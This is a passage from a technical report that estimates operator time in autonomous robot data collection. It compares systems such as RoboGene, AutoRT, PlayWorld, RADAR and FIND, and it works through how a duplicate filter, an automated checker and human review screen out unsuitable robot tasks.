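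Any language model that writes tasks would save the same design time, with or without RoboGene's controls. The researchers give no time estimate for tasks that GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on their own, or for proposals that nobody reviews. As a rough comparison using the same per-step times, people would need 47.5 hours to read and try 900 tasks from a general-purpose model and correct half of them, only seven hours more than RoboGene's total. The variety and feasibility of RoboGene's tasks are a better argument for its controls than the time saved.

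The totals are typical times multiplied by the number of tasks, so they are only as accurate as those times. If a designer needed five minutes per task instead of 10.9, the saving would fall from 80% to 65%. The correction rate matters much less. The estimate uses RoboGene's final rate of 2% for all 900 tasks, but using its initial 6% throughout would add less than an hour.

The table omits some of the work. RoboGene's designers had to build the object and skill lists and label scenario-object pairs before the system could generate any tasks. Someone also has to lay out the objects for each task. If this took two minutes per task, it would add 30 hours to each total. Corrected tasks may need another set of trials, which would add 45 minutes for RoboGene and 3.7 hours for manual design.

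### Trying fewer tasks on the robot

Physical trials take 37.5 of RoboGene's 40.45 hours, or 93%, while reading every task takes 2.5 hours. A laboratory that wants to save time should therefore look for savings in the trials before it cuts back on reading.

Trying one task in five would reduce the trials to 7.5 hours and the total to about 10 hours, but it would miss most of the faults that only a trial can reveal. At a correction rate of 2%, about 18 of the 900 tasks need correction. If all of these faults could be found only in trials, a random fifth of the tasks would include about four of them, and the other 14 would remain. At the initial rate of 6%, about 43 would remain. The system's memory would also receive less feedback, which matters because some problems, such as the Franka arms' mirrored controls, are hard to foresee from a written description.

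The same 7.5 hours would cover one attempt at every task instead of five attempts at a fifth of them. This is usually the better use of the time, because a task that the robot can't do at all will fail on the first attempt. A single attempt gives less information about tasks that succeed only sometimes, since a task with a 60% success rate would pass 60% of the time. Operators could make four more attempts at any task that fails the first. With RoboGene's feasibility of 99%, about nine tasks would fail the first attempt, and the extra attempts would take only 18 minutes.

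The trials add less operator time if the laboratory keeps the recordings of successful ones as demonstrations. Five successful trials could supply a third of the 15 demonstrations per task that Zhang and colleagues used for pre-training. A laboratory that plans to teleoperate every task anyway saves little operator time by skipping the trials.

Trials can't replace reading the proposed tasks, because a feasible task can still be unsafe. Someone should read each task before its first trial, since the trial itself could cause an accident.

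### Supervision and teleoperation in AutoRT

RoboGene's estimate covers the work only until people have approved the tasks. The robots then have to collect the data, and somebody usually has to watch them. In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, so each hour a robot ran took 12 to 20 minutes of a person's time. With up to eight stationary robots per person, it took at least 7.5 minutes.

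The supervisors were also the teleoperators, which limited how often the system could choose teleoperation. With three robots per person, Ahn and colleagues kept it below a third of the episodes, because at a third the robots would occupy that person full-time on average, assuming episodes of equal length. Even below that limit, robots sometimes have to wait. If each robot needs a teleoperator 30% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need one at once about 22% of the time.

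AutoRT's success rates give a rough idea of when supervising robots produces more successful episodes per operator hour than teleoperating one. Teleoperation succeeded in 82% of episodes and the scripted pick in 21%, but one person can supervise several robots running the script. If all episodes take equally long, the person has to supervise at least four robots for the script to produce more successes, because 0.82 divided by 0.21 is 3.9. For RT-2, which succeeded in 4.7% of episodes, the person would have to supervise at least 18.

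Three to five mobile robots per person is close to this break-even point, so AutoRT's scripted data did not take much less operator time per success than teleoperated data. With eight stationary robots, the script would produce about twice as many successes per hour as a teleoperator. Neither comparison accounts for the wider range of movements in teleoperated data or any use a laboratory might have for failed attempts.

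Ahn and colleagues report that AutoRT could start collecting data in a new building within a day, because only the driving limits had to change. The software also needed a map of each building, but it made the map once and shared it among the robots.

### How many robots one person can run

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, calculates it as

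fan-out = activity time / interaction time,

where activity time is the average interval between the moments when a drone needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. In pilot tests, a drone needed someone about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could handle about seven drones.

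*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives another version, which goes back to work by Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far. The two formulas agree if activity time covers the whole cycle, including the interaction. If activity time covers only the time the robot spends without a person, the first formula gives one robot fewer.

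Real operators may reach their limit sooner than a formula predicts. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises studies by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search task. Adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, although Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

There is also a minimum number of robots if the aim is to keep a teleoperator busy. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes robot arms that do the easy parts of a task by themselves and queue for a person to do the hard parts. If the person finishes *R*ₕ parts per minute and each arm gets *R*ₜ parts ready per minute, the number of arms should be at least

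*N* = 1 + *R*ₕ/*R*ₜ.

If a person finishes two parts a minute and each arm needs two minutes to get a part ready, five arms are just enough to keep the person from waiting. Four arms prepare parts while the person drives the fifth.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how much of an operator's time robots would take, based on measurements of a single robot arm. In the task that needed the least help of the four tested, a person spent 21 seconds helping during 2,472 seconds of robot operation. In the task that needed the most, a person spent 42 seconds helping during 1,365 seconds. At those rates, ten robots would take up 8.5% of one operator's time on the first task and 30.8% on the second. These are averages, so several robots could still need help at the same moment. Nobody has tested the estimate with ten robots.

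Sharing a person among robots can also reduce performance. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at a time as they pushed through clutter to reach objects. If every attempt ran to its five-minute limit, 20 attempts would take 25 minutes of operator time instead of 100. The robots succeeded somewhat less often than when the person guided one at a time, and planning took slightly longer.

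These formulas count only the time when a robot needs help. AutoRT also needed someone to keep the mobile robots in sight, which takes the whole hour even if nothing goes wrong. A better controller would reduce interventions, but a supervisor still could not leave the room unless the laboratory also had a barrier or other protection.

The formulas can, however, be used to estimate how much time it would take to approve tasks during operation. Suppose each episode takes two minutes and a person spends ten seconds reading the chosen task. With five robots, reading would take 50 seconds of every two minutes, or 42% of the supervisor's time. With eight, it would take 67%. A supervisor could hardly do this while watching the robots. Systems that write tasks in advance avoid this conflict because someone can read the list before the robots start, but the reader cannot see the scene as it will be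 when the robot acts.

### Long runs with little supervision

Three systems from 2026 aim to run with much less human help than AutoRT, mainly by restricting what the robot can attempt and by letting it start each attempt from whatever state the last one left.

PlayWorld, the system that ran for up to eight hours at a time, gives its task proposer the most freedom of the three. Yin and colleagues describe no constitution, separate checker, quota or duplicate filter. The laboratory's choice of objects partly replaced these controls by leaving the robot few ways to do harm. The main experiments used a bowl, a carrot and a toy bear, then two blocks, and then a towel. People monitored the robot occasionally and sometimes reset the scene, but the researchers do not report how long this took.

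The 30 hours of recordings contained many near-identical movements. The researchers adjusted how often each kind of recording appeared in training instead of filtering the proposals. They sorted the recordings into five groups by how closely their images resembled those from successful human demonstrations. Over the course of training, the closest group's share of the samples fell from 50% to 10%, while the share from each of the two most unusual groups rose from 5% to 25%. Repetition therefore took up robot time but little operator time. Impossible tasks were also less of a problem than in AutoRT, because the project trained a model to predict video, for which a missed grasp is a useful example.

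*RADAR* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) restricts the tasks more tightly. A vision-language model first lists the objects in view, then plans tasks with those objects and matches each step to a human demonstration from a library that needs only two to five. The model also plans how to undo each task, reversing the steps in order. If the robot has put a cube in a box and closed the lid, for example, it must open the lid before it takes the cube out. If the reset fails, the system treats the altered scene as a new starting point and plans another task.

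After a successful reset, RADAR repeats the same task. The published procedure has no limit on the number of repeats, so a laboratory that wanted variety would have to add one. Repeated practice also depends on the reset working. If the task and its reset each succeed 90% of the time, the robot completes both in 81% of cycles and has a 12% chance of completing ten cycles in a row.

The abstract claims that RADAR completely removes people from the collection cycle, but the experiments don't test this. In simulation, the software restored the scene between attempts. For the tests on a real arm, the paper gives examples but no success rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fully reliable resets remain an open problem.

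The best record of human help comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*. Their system, FIND, chooses from eight fixed tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model works out which tasks are possible in the current scene. The software then favours those with a low success rate over the last 20 attempts, using the weight

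*w* = max(ε, 1 − *p*),

where *p* is the recent success rate and ε is a small minimum. A task that succeeds 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.6, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.1. The minimum acts as a floor, so the robot still occasionally practises tasks it has mastered.

In a six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects that were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The robot needed help about every 12 minutes on average, and its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

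If each reset took 30 seconds, the person would have worked for only 15 minutes in six hours, but they would have had to stay nearby. If faults came at random every 12 minutes on average and the robot stopped at each one, a person who visited once an hour would get only about 12 minutes of robot operation per visit. FIND could save a lot of labour in a room where somebody is already working, but it is not ready to run overnight.

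The fixed list also moves work to the start of the project. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in total, and defined which tasks were possible in which scenes, but nobody then had to read new proposals. The remaining errors are choices of impossible tasks. The model the researchers used chose a possible task in 96 of 100 test scenes.

| System | Limits on tasks | How the robot continues | Human help reported |
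|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | A few objects on the table, limits on joint movement | Moves straying objects back to the centre | Occasional monitoring and resets, not timed |
| RADAR | Objects in view, a small library of demonstrations | Reverses the task or plans from the new scene | No long run reported |
| FIND | Eight fixed tasks, a check of what is possible | Chooses another task that suits the scene | 30 resets in six hours |

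Saving operator time is worthwhile only if the robot learns enough from the data. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tested several imitation learning methods that train a robot on data it collected itself. Across seven simulated and real-world tasks, the extra data improved performance by only around 10%. Collecting more human demonstrations often helped much more. They concluded that autonomous collection is harder to scale up than earlier work had suggested.

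FIND's results are more encouraging, since average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. FIND learns by reinforcement, which can use failures as well as successes, so the earlier result may not apply to it. But Fang and colleagues did not compare FIND with spending the same time on more demonstrations. At FIND's pace of 47 seconds per attempt, a person could record about 456 demonstrations in six hours, more than doubling the original 400. A laboratory that has to keep someone in the room should run this comparison before it invests in autonomy.

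### An order for the controls

When the proposer writes tasks in advance, the controls can run in this order:

```
quota: choose which objects and skills to request
proposer: write tasks, with the rules in the prompt
duplicate filter: group similar tasks, pass on one per group
checker: apply the rules
person: read every task that remains
if the person approves the task:
    add it to the store and update the quota's counters
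otherwise:
    log the reason and pass the group's next task to the checker
```

Human review comes after the two automatic steps because people's time is the most expensive, and those steps remove tasks that nobody then has to read. Any physical trial should come after the review because it takes longer and could be dangerous.

The order of the duplicate filter and the checker hardly affects operator time. Running the filter first saves calls to a language model, but dangerous proposals can then be logged only as duplicates. To find them, the software can send a sample of the filter's rejections to the checker later, or the laboratory can run the checker first and pay for the extra calls.

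The filter groups similar tasks instead of keeping only the first, so the checker can reject pouring water on a laptop and still receive the plant task from the same group.

As in RoboGene, the counters change only when a person approves a task. Tasks should also be added to the store of earlier tasks only after approval, so that a rejected task can't block a good one. The system still needs a separate count of attempts to keep the quota from getting stuck.

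### Following 1,000 proposals

The following example applies this order to 1,000 proposals. It combines rates from AutoRT with invented ones:

- As in AutoRT's ordinary scenes, 12% of the proposals (120) are unsuitable. Of the 880 acceptable ones, 480 are new and 400 repeat another task.
- The duplicate filter removes 82.5% of the repeats and one in six of the other tasks, the rates at a threshold of 0.85 in the earlier invented test.
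- The checker has AutoRT's recall of 55% and false rejection rate of 12%.
- A person reads every remaining task for ten seconds, with 80% recall and a false rejection rate of 2%.
- Mistakes at each step are independent, and the laboratory discards rejected tasks, including any others in their groups.

| Stage | New and acceptable | Repeats | Unsuitable | Total | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
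| Proposed | 480 | 400 | 120 | 1,000 | – |
| After the duplicate filter | 400 | 70 | 100 | 570 | – |
| After the checker | 352 | 62 | 45 | 459 | – |
| After the person | 345 | 60 | 9 | 414 | 76 minutes |

The filter raises the share of unsuitable proposals from 12% to 17.5%, because it removes mostly harmless repeats. The checker then lowers the share to 9.8%, and the person lowers it to 2.2%. If the person read all 1,000 proposals first, the same tasks would remain at the end, but the reading would take 167 minutes, about an hour and a half longer than when the person reads last.

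Discarding rejected tasks instead of correcting them also saves time. The person rejects about 45 tasks. At RoboGene's rates, correcting each one and summarising the feedback would take 90 seconds, or about 67 minutes for all of them, which would nearly double the operator time. A laboratory could write up only the rejections that reveal a new kind of problem and let the model replace the rest.

Supervising the robots would take far longer than reading their proposed tasks. If robots recorded each of the 414 tasks 12 times, at two minutes per episode, they would run for about 166 hours. That requires 33 hours of supervision with one person for every five robots, or 21 hours with one for every eight. Reading every task adds less than 4% to the 33 hours and about 6% to the 21 hours. When people have to supervise the robots anyway, reviewing only a sample of tasks saves little time.

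### When people can read only a tenth of the tasks

If the person reads only a random tenth of the tasks that pass the checker, reading takes about eight minutes instead of 76, but 41 unsuitable tasks remain instead of nine. The table shows how many unsuitable tasks would remain if the laboratory also improved one of its controls.

| Improvement | Every task read | One task in ten read |
|---|---|---|
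| None | 9.0 | 41.4 |
| The checker's recall rises from 55% to 85% | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| The person's recall rises from 80% to 95% | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| Better rules in the prompt halve the unsuitable proposals | 4.5 | 20.7 |

If the person reads every task, improving their recall helps most. If they read one task in ten, the same improvement removes less than one unsuitable task, while the better checker removes about 28. When the person cannot read every task, the laboratory should therefore focus on improving the checker and the rules. Having the person read the riskiest tenth of tasks instead of a random tenth would also help. If that tenth contained 60% of the unsuitable tasks, about 23 unsuitable tasks would remain without any other improvement.

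Assuming that mistakes are independent probably overstates how effective human review is. A person may overlook the same hazards as the checker, as the testers of Claude Code often did. If a person who read everything caught only 40% of the checker's misses, 27 unsuitable tasks would remain.

Quotas mainly affect how many useful tasks the laboratory gets. If a quota cut the repeats among the 1,000 proposals from 400 to 200 and new acceptable tasks replaced them, the laboratory would end up with 489 new acceptable tasks instead of 345. Reading would take 96 minutes, slightly less per new task than before. But if the quota also doubled the number of unsuitable proposals, 18 would remain if people reviewed every task, and about 83 if they reviewed one in ten. A laboratory that adds a quota should measure the change in unsuitable proposals before it reduces the share of tasks people read.
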